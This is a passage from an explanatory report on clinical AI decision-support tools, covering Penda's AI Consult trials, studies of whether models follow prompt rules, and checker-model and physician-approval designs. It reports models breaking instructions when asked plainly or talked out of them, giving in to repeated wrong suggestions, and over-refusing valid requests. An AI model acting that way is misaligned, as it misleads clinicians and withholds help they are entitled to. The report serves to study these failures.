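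Other changes made the tool more lenient. In early tests, the model raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The missing details were reasonable to request, but recording them all would have required too drastic a change in note-taking for busy clinics. The prompt for clinical notes now includes the phrase "Dialed-up threshold" and reserves red for gaps directly relevant to the patient's complaint. For example, a missing sexual history should not trigger a red alert for a mild sore throat.

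The same prompt contains three separate instructions not to penalise missing laboratory results, which clinicians usually do not have at that stage. The repetition suggests that one instruction was not enough.

Clinicians also reported in surveys and online discussions that the tool recommended tests their clinics could not perform. The prompt for investigations now excludes tests that normally require a larger hospital. If such a test is important, the model should return yellow and recommend a referral.

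Fewer interruptions can mean more missed errors, as in the earlier example of an alert threshold. Korom and colleagues do not report how many alerts each revision removed or how many of those were useful, so the effect of the more lenient wording on missed errors is unknown.

### Problems with timing, display and speed

Penda first planned to run the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Tests showed this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore made the model run when the clinician leaves a field in the record.

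The new trigger could cause a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field. The software then sent the unfinished text for review, which could produce another red alert. No instruction to the model could have reliably fixed this. The engineers changed the code so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a review.

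Penda also changed the display. The first design had only red pop-ups, so it couldn't flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. Penda added the yellow bell for those problems. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was coming.

Penda's staff discovered that the tool was slow only after launch, when they watched clinicians at work in every clinic. With many clinicians using it at once, its feedback arrived too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

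### Alerts that clinicians left in red

Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025. For the other half it ran in shadow mode.

This gave Penda a comparison for its main measure, the "left in red" rate. A visit counts as left in red if the final review of any part of the record is red. When a clinician changes a decision after an alert, the model reviews the record again and usually returns a milder colour. A high rate can therefore mean that clinicians do not see the alerts, do not read them, or disagree with them.

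At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so they focused on the clinicians instead.

From March, experienced users at each clinic coached their colleagues, and Penda's clinical leaders presented real cases where acting on a red alert had improved care. Each clinician was shown their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many of them. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for an alert to change the prescription.

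The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable. Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which a first review was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%.

The measure counts against clinicians even when they are right to reject an alert. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. By the end of the study, about a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. Unless the model was always right about their patients, some of them were probably deferring to it when it was wrong. Ranking clinicians by how often they leave visits in red could easily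 encourage automation bias.

### The first study

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups of clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics, and after some left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study concerned a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

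From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These are relative reductions. The results imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that active deployment matters. That is plausible, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

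A bigger concern is that the physicians rated written records. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore be better record-keeping, especially for history-taking. Better notes are less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, from 59% of visits to 52%. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

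Visits also took longer with the tool, lasting a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients had follow-up data.

Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven for patients whose clinicians had the tool and five for the others. Each group included one death.

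- A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. In shadow mode, the model had raised several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see.
- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician with the tool. The model had raised red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

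The model detected the danger in both cases. If the alert for the infant never reached the screen, better wording in the prompt would have made no difference.

In three other reports from the group with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of them, the patient received a drug contraindicated in the first three months of pregnancy, an error a conventional software check might have caught.

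None of the reports showed the tool's advice causing harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reports depend on staff noticing a problem and raising it. The physicians who reviewed the first version found harmful advice by reading the records themselves.

OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The random assignment and blind ratings limit how much this could have influenced the results, but a study by people with less at stake was clearly desirable.

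### The randomised trial

Many of the researchers who had reviewed the first version then ran a larger test of patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers across all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolling 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda.

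The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

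The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the other. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped or harmed patients on this measure.

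The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be a large effect for an alert system, since many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The results suggest that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The written records again improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But specific measures of care changed little. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, counting no antibiotics as correct where appropriate. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve either. These results make it more plausible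 that the tool improves notes more than care.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so good alerts evidently do not ensure that clinicians decide well. Unlike the previous study, which used rankings and coaching, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may show what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on.

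Earlier use of the tool may have hidden part of its effect. The trial began four days after the first study ended, at the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, but independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues also call it safe but add that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

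A 14-day measure can also miss important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri thinks the child would have gone home on any other day. One such diagnosis could change a child's life without noticeably changing the treatment failure rate among thousands of patients.

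### What the studies leave open about the prompts

Both studies compared clinicians who had the whole tool with clinicians who did not. Neither compared different versions of a prompt, so nobody knows how much the guideline summary, the examples or the relaxed threshold for history contributed. In the first study, Penda was still revising the prompts in the opening month, while it changed the software and prepared to coach clinicians.

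Clinicians' ratings weakly suggest that the revisions helped. Clinicians could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the share of thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. But they rated only one reply in eight, and the drop may reflect faster replies as much as better ones.

Comparing the tool's final colours with the physicians' ratings in the first study provides more useful evidence. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

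| Part of the record | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, red visits had the most errors and green visits the fewest. For investigations, the colours were not clearly related to the errors, so that prompt is an obvious candidate for revision. Even among visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, the physicians found a treatment error in a third, so a clinician who takes the tick as approval could easily miss one.

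Developers could test the prompts separately by running old and new versions on the same stored visits and comparing the colours with physicians' ratings. The prompts are public, and Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the data for their 2,000 reviewed visits within a year of publication. Running one version on all of those visits would cost about $80, at the trial's average model cost of four cents a patient. The comparison would show which alerts a new prompt adds or removes, but not how clinicians would respond to them.

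Measuring the response would take another trial. Korom told TIME after the first study that Penda "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this", but a trial comparing two prompts would give every clinician the tool. It would also need fewer patients if it measured how often an alert led to a correct change in care, because that happens far more often than treatment failure.

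## Do models follow the instructions they are given?

Penda's studies did not test its prompts separately from the rest of the tool. Other researchers have tested instructions in isolation by giving a model a rule and counting how often the model broke it.

### A prompt based on FDA's criteria

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a prompt could stop two LLMs from giving the kind of advice the FDA regulates. It used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

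The prompt described the model as a decision-support tool, not authorised by FDA, in an outpatient physician's office. It then set two rules paraphrased from FDA's criteria for exempt software. The model could only give information or recommendations to a health professional, and its advice could not "replace or direct a healthcare professional's judgment". The prompt's example of a violation was a specific treatment directive, especially in a severe acute illness.

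The researchers invented a patient for each of five specialties. They asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 emergency replies per model.

On preventive care, every final reply followed the rules. Llama-3 began to break them four times, but an apology quickly replaced the text, which suggests a separate filter. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 replies and Llama-3 in 13. The researchers then added 48 examples of regulated and exempt software, copied verbatim from FDA's guidance, and the overall rates stayed the same. In most cases a plain request was enough to get the models to break the rules, though deliberate attempts to talk them out of the rules also often worked.

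The emergency results probably make prompts look weaker than they are. A useful reply about a cardiac arrest almost has to be directive, and the prompt contained no instructions for what to do instead. Withholding advice on resuscitation to protect a model's regulatory status would hardly make it safer. Weissman and colleagues also seem to have used the public chat services, in which case they gave the rules in an ordinary message instead of a system prompt. They acknowledge that other prompting methods might have worked better.

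The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, which lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, because aspirin treats neither condition.

The sepsis scenario is the most relevant to the antibiotic tool, whose intended use excludes suspected sepsis. In that scenario, GPT-4 recommended intravenous antibiotics despite its instructions. The antibiotic tool's prompt is better in one respect, because it gives the model the alternative of replying that the question is outside its purpose and stopping there.

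### Turning observed errors into an instruction

In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's errors into types, wrote an instruction against them and tested again, much as a developer would after a bad test. The assistant they studied was for patients, so the results may not fully apply to tools for clinicians.

The questions came from 73 people having surgery for skin cancer. While they waited for a surgeon to close the real wound, they practised caring for a mock one on their face. The procedure had 14 steps, including washing their hands, applying Vaseline and taping down a dressing. A voice on a smartwatch guided them, and a researcher controlled what it said. The patients asked 171 questions. The researchers later gave each one to LLMs as text, along with the conversation leading up to it.

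Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 depended on information that the written procedure could not provide. For example, the answer to "Is this the tape?" depends on what the patient is holding, and the model had no camera.

The researchers, who included a medical professional, identified five types of error.

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Gives incorrect or potentially harmful guidance | It said that one particular side of the dressing must face the wound, though either side would do |
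| Visual | Treats something it cannot see as known | It confirmed that a packet contained Vaseline |
| Premature | Introduces a later step too soon | Asked whether to throw away the old gauze, it said yes and told the patient to wash the wound |
| Unanswered | Does not address the question | A patient confused the gauze with the non-stick dressing, and it just repeated the instruction to use the gauze |
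| Ignored | Treats something already established as unknown | It said it did not know whether the counter was clean, after the patient had cleaned it |

In the main test, seven models received a general prompt that did not warn about these errors. When the prompt came with only the conversation, an average of 68% of replies contained at least one error. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a four-page aftercare handout as well reduced it to 55%.

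They then added an instruction not to infer anything about the patient's situation that the model could not observe, and not to move on until the conversation had established that the current step was complete. When information was missing, the model was to offer a description, give a criterion the patient could check, or ask for clarification. They ran this test on six models, three from the main test and three newer ones.

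| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven | Six, three of them newer |
| Average error rate over the three amounts of information | 62% | 47.5% |
| Lowest error rate | 39% | 28.1% |

The averages differ by 14.5 percentage points, but the instruction may not account for all of the difference, because half the models had changed. Bali and colleagues report that the instruction improved performance, but they give no average without it for the same six models. All five types of error still occurred with the instruction in place. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a patient, "Yes, that appears to be the Vaseline."

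Even if the models had followed the instruction perfectly, many errors would have remained. The instruction mainly targeted visual and premature errors, which made up about a third of errors in the main test when the models had the handout. Eliminating both types would have cut the error rate from 55% to roughly 37%. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers, and an instruction to be careful about what the patient is holding does not include facts such as which side of a dressing to use.

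The figures measure errors rather than harm, so mentioning the next step a little early counts as an error even if it would not have harmed the patient. GPT-4o did the scoring and agreed with human reviewers on about 84% of the replies they checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reported figures also cover only one version of the instruction, and a developer who kept revising it might do better.

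The researchers' reference replies may be the most useful part of the study for a developer. The researchers had the same text as the models and could not see the patient either. When a question depended on something unseen, they usually neither guessed nor refused. They described the object in 36 of the 171 cases, gave the patient a criterion in five and asked for clarification in four. When asked about the Vaseline, for example, they replied that it was in a labelled packet.

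The antibiotic tool could handle missing information in the same way. If a GP asks whether a patient's kidney function is stable and the record contains only one eGFR result, the model could explain that one result cannot show a trend and suggest comparing it with an earlier one. Instructing the model to do this is more useful than telling it "do not guess", because the GP then knows what to do next.

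### Why the full procedure made models skip ahead

Giving the models the full procedure reduced errors overall but made one error, introducing a later step, more common. In the main test, 35 replies made this error only with the procedure, compared with seven that made it only without. The error became more common in six of the seven models, the exception being Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Bali and colleagues explain that the procedure showed the models what came next but not whether the patient had finished the current step. One patient asked, "Do I do it?" while washing their hands. Without the procedure, the model's reply stayed with hand washing, but with it the reply moved on to the next step, though nothing in the conversation showed that the patient had finished. The aftercare handout also added text but did not cause the same shift, which supports this explanation.

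Guidelines for clinicians also describe treatments in sequence. A passage on bladder infections might name a first-choice antibiotic, then a second choice for when the first fails or a urine culture shows resistance. If the antibiotic tool retrieved the whole passage, the model could discuss the second choice before anyone had a culture result. The developer could retrieve only the part that applies to the current decision, or tell the model the culture result or that there isn't one yet. Withholding the guidance entirely would be a mistake, because errors in the wound-care study were most common when the models had neither the procedure nor the handout.

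### False details and illogical requests

A clinician's question can contain a mistake, such as a mistyped drug or a test result from another patient's record. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such mistakes. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease, and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, one model described the non-existent "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

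The researchers then added a short warning to the prompt. The average failure rate across six models fell from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, did not help significantly. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), ran a similar test on GPT-5. Without a warning, GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o, but with one it failed much less often.

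Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to produce false claims about 50 pairs of drug names, where both names in each pair referred to the same drug. A request might be to explain why acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to object, but GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied every time.

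The researchers tried two additions to the prompt, one permitting the model to reject a request and the other asking it to recall the relevant facts first. Permission alone led GPT-4o and GPT-4 to reject just over 60% of the requests but made little difference to the two Llama models. Using both additions worked much better.

| Failure | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
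| Elaborates on an invented detail | Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| | GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| | GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |
| Does not reject an illogical drug request | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 38% |
| | GPT-4o | 100% | 6% at most |
| | Llama3-70B | 58% | 8% |

These are the best results for instructions in any of the clinical studies, but the models had an advantage in both tests because everything they needed was in the request or in their training data. In the wound-care study, they needed to know what the patient was holding, and no instruction could have supplied that information.

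The prompt that worked best against illogical requests is also hard to use. As Chen and colleagues point out, a developer would have to know in advance which fact exposes each false request. A reminder about brand names will not help a model detect that a GP has confused two drugs with similar names.

Neither figure for the invented details shows the warning's drawbacks. The warning may also have made models doubt real but unusual findings, and a tool that questioned every rare disease would soon annoy specialists. The first of those studies could not detect such doubt because every case in it contained a false detail.

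A model can also refuse a request without giving the correct reason. With both additions to the prompt, the smallest model, Llama3-8B, did this for 66% of the illogical drug requests. A clinician who gets such a refusal cannot tell whether the question was wrong or the tool was overcautious.

Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. They fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections, then tested them on 100 false requests about cancer drugs that had not appeared in the training. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. Neither model's scores on general knowledge tests fell much.

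The fine-tuned models answered valid requests less often. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama3-8B with 12. The paper describes this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. That seems too generous, since a clinical tool that refused a quarter of reasonable questions would be frustrating to use. But 20 requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate reliably.

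### Prompts that help one task and harm another

Developers also use prompts to improve a model's clinical reasoning, but these prompts can make it worse. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance across clinical decision-making tasks* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested MedPrompt, a well-known prompting method, on published teaching cases. MedPrompt has the model write out its reasoning, shows it few-shot examples, and asks each question several times, reordering the answer options each time.

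The table shows accuracy before and after, using the version that picks examples similar to the case in question.

| Task | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing diagnostic tests | 25% → 37% | 47% → 72% | 39% → 42% |
| Choosing essential immediate steps | 62% → 59% | 75% → 74% | 62% → 74% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 69% → 59% | 62% → 48% | Little change |
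| Recommending treatment | 71% → 50% | No change | 73% → 70% |

All three models got better at choosing tests, the task on which they had initially scored lowest. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and ChatGPT-4o's treatment recommendations became much worse. Randomly chosen examples sometimes worked better than similar ones. With random examples, Llama's accuracy at choosing tests rose to 63%.

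The study used only 36 cases, not all of which included every task, and set aside 30% of them as a source of examples. That left only about eight cases for testing the choice of immediate steps. The scoring measured the share of correct options that a model selected, with no stated penalty for wrong ones, so a model that selected every option would have scored 100%. Some of the apparent losses may therefore come from prompts that made the models more selective, which is not always bad for patients.

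Even so, the results are a reason for caution with prompts that cover several tasks. Penda used a separate prompt for each part of the record, so it could change the examples for investigations without changing those for treatment. A developer with a single prompt would have to retest every task after each change.

### Many instructions at once

A model that usually follows each instruction can still break at least one in many replies. The invented prompt for the antibiotic tool contains about eight instructions. If the model followed each one 98% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all eight in about 85% of replies (0.98^8 ≈ 0.85). With 80 instructions, it would follow all of them in about 20% of replies.

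*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models followed individual instructions fairly reliably, but the share of replies that followed all of them fell as the number of instructions grew. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as a word limit, words to avoid or an exact opening line. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to old or small models.

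Few clinical prompts contain 80 rules about wording, and breaking one such rule may not matter. The GP loses nothing if the antibiotic tool gives the reasons against a drug before the reasons for it, but could make the wrong decision if the tool omits the warning that the eGFR is out of date. The developer should therefore measure compliance with each important instruction separately, since an overall score could improve while the only dangerous failure became more common.

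The layout of instructions seems to matter less than their position. Eliav compared headings and bullet points, plain text, ordinary paragraphs and tables, and found no format that worked best for every model. Moving 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's message had a larger effect in most models, but the better position varied by model. A developer who switches suppliers would need to test the position again.

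Repeating instructions looks more promising. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of research on how models cope with growing demands, reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. Penda's decision to state one rule three times therefore looks sensible, even if it came from trial and error. But a developer can repeat only a few instructions, because repeating all of them would just make the prompt longer.

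Long documents can also make models refuse to answer too often. Eliav asked models about facts in a made-up encyclopaedia of up to 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most answers were accurate up to between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The models never made up a missing fact, but near the limit of the length they could handle, they refused to answer in as many as 79% to 90% of cases. A maker who pastes a patient's whole record and several guidelines into the prompt could cause the same over-refusal, and rewording the instructions would probably not fix it.

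### Long conversations

Models also follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested this over 50 turns. Compliance fell even when the user gave one instruction at the start and never changed it. When users added or replaced instructions, it fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

*IHBench* (2026) examined voice assistants that must follow a set workflow, which makes them closer to a clinical tool. In 24 of 26 configurations, the assistant became less likely to do its task properly as the conversation got longer. On average, the odds of success fell by about 3% with each turn. The decline was about 5% a turn for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and under 2% for the others. Hospitals may prefer open-weight models because patient data can stay on their own computers, so they have particular reason to test long conversations.

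A model can also give in when a clinician repeats a wrong suggestion. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models by suggesting incorrect answers to medical questions over several turns. Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower than when it saw each question all at once, depending on the question set. Qwen 3 32B's was 40 to 60 points lower. Even a model with only a 5% chance of giving in at each turn would have a 26% chance of doing so within six turns.

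This matters for the antibiotic tool because a GP who favours nitrofurantoin might ask about it repeatedly, mentioning each time that the patient has taken it before. The model should still quote the limit of 45 in its sixth reply. A test set of single questions would not show whether it does.

The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models drifted from their instructions and then stabilized, and that reminders of the goal reduced the drift. This is compatible with the other results, since compliance can level off at a point that is still too low for clinical use. Software can automatically insert a reminder before every reply.

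Starting a new conversation for each question avoids most of the problem. Penda's tool does this for every review, but this means it can't take its earlier advice into account. The antibiotic tool could do the same and carry over only the facts the GP has confirmed, such as a recent blood test.

### How far an instruction can lower a failure rate

In studies that measured failures with and without an instruction, the failure rate was usually lower with the instruction but never zero. The reduction varied too much for a developer to assume a typical figure, ranging from just under a quarter in the wound-care study, where some of the models had also changed, to at least 94% for GPT-4o when given illogical drug requests.

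Whether the remaining failures are acceptable depends on how often records contain false details and how much harm each failure could do. Suppose a clinic network has 1,000 visits a day and ten of the records contain a false detail. At GPT-5's rates, the model would elaborate on about 45 of these details a week without the one-line warning and about five with it. Five a week may be tolerable if the false detail is usually a misspelt test that any clinician would notice, but it is not tolerable if the detail is a drug allergy.

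Newer models may well do better. None of the clinical studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5 responded to a warning much more readily than GPT-4o did. But without the warning, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, so a newer model does not make the warning unnecessary.

The evidence favours instructions that specify a situation the model can recognise from the text and what to do in that situation, such as "If the eGFR is missing or more than three months old, say so first." "Do not tell the prescriber what to do" fits this description less well, because a reply can be directive in many ways and the instruction offers no alternative. The instruction just before it in the invented prompt, to give options with reasons for and against each, probably does more to keep the reply from becoming an order.

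## Which constraints should be built into software instead of written in a prompt?

A good instruction makes failures rarer but seldom eliminates them. If the remaining failures could do serious harm, the developer can enforce the limit outside the prompt. Here are three ways to do so, from the least to the most strict:

1. A second model checks each draft before the user sees it.
2. Software holds the output until a clinician approves it.
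3. Deterministic code makes the clinical calculation, and the model only handles the conversation.

The main examples below are all tools for patients. Their designs would work much the same way in a tool for clinicians, but their results may not apply there.

### A second model that checks drafts

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system that answers patients' medical questions in five steps:

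1. A small model sorts the question into one of six categories, such as a request for a prescription, and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important facts are missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions.
2. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, such as "do not prescribe".
3. GPT-4o-mini drafts a reply under those instructions.
4. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives the draft two separate scores from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for false content.
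5. Code releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini revises the draft using the checker's feedback, up to three times. If the reply still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to see a professional.

The scores for clinical risk and false content are separate because a reply can be accurate but unsafe, or harmless but false. In one example, a draft blamed migraines on an invented condition, "trigeminal-hypothalamic cortisol pathway dysfunction". The draft scored 2 for clinical risk, low enough for release, but 3 for false content, so the system revised it.

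The researchers compared the system with GPT-4o-mini alone on three sets of test questions. The table shows the share of replies that scored 2 or lower on both scales.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60.0% | 99.5% |

These results are weaker than they look because the model that decides whether to release a reply also supplies the scores, so a false statement it misses counts as a success. In a separate test, it scored false answers higher than true ones only about 77% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it is worse at detecting false statements that sound plausible, which readers are most likely to believe.

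The revision loop also contributed little. Revisions and blocks affected fewer than 2% of the questions in each set, so they cannot explain improvements of 13 to 40 percentage points. Most of the benefit probably came from the instructions the system chose for each question before drafting a reply. On PatientSafeBench, those instructions alone cut unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8%, although the model still gave unsafe replies to 11.3% of requests for a prescription.

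The paper credits the checkers with more of the improvement, based on tests with parts of the system removed. Those tests are hard to interpret. Removing the clinical-risk score raised the share of drafts revised from 0.5% to 60.5%, even though it left one less reason to revise a draft.

A checker can also reject good replies. When a woman who was six months pregnant asked about aspirin, GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her doctor and explained that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The paper rates this reply 4 for clinical risk, though the reply largely agrees with the guidelines the paper cites. CareGuardAI's version left out pre-eclampsia and only referred her to her obstetrician or midwife, which would be over-refusal in a tool for clinicians.

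Checking also takes time. The system averaged 13.8 seconds per question, whereas Penda's engineers had to get their tool's response time below three seconds for it to be useful during a visit.

### Errors that both models make

Suppose that 50 of a tool's 1,000 replies contain a serious error. A checker that detects 80% of these errors would block 40 of the bad replies and miss ten. If it also wrongly blocked 5% of the 950 sound replies, that would be about 48, more than the bad replies it blocked.

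The 80% figure is an average over many kinds of error, and the checker may miss some kinds almost every time. If both models learned an outdated kidney-function limit in training, the checker would approve the mistake however often the developer ran it. A checker from another company may not help much, since nine models from several developers failed on many of the same questions in the oncology study described earlier.

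The developer can reduce this problem by giving the checker evidence instead of relying on its memory. For the antibiotic tool, the checker could receive the retrieved guidance and the patient's blood results, then answer a narrow question, such as whether every statement about kidney function matches the guidance.

A second model is most useful for enforcing limits on wording. Conventional code can find a number that does not belong in a reply, but it would struggle to recognise all the ways of telling a prescriber what to do. The developer should test this model against clinicians' judgements, including on good replies that it should leave alone.

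### Holding advice for a physician

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research system that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that takes a patient's history but leaves all individual advice to a physician. "Individual advice" means a diagnosis or a recommendation, such as a test or treatment, tailored to that patient.

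AMIE first asks about symptoms and medical history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses. Finally, it summarises what it has learned and lets the patient correct the summary. The model has instructions not to give advice, but the researchers thought instructions alone were not enough, partly because worried patients press for answers. A second model therefore checks every reply for advice and can revise it up to three times.

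After the conversation, AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees these beside the full transcript and can edit them. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

In this design, software holds the message until a physician approves it. The ban on advice during the conversation is weaker because it depends on a prompt and a second model, so a patient could still receive advice before any physician has seen the case.

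The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants interviewed the same simulated patients under the same ban on advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

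| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged overall quality favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

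None of AMIE's lapses was definitely individual advice. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Individual advice is hard to define. When three raters labelled earlier conversations for it, they agreed on only 80% of replies. Only one rater judged each interview in the main study, so the small difference between AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants means little.

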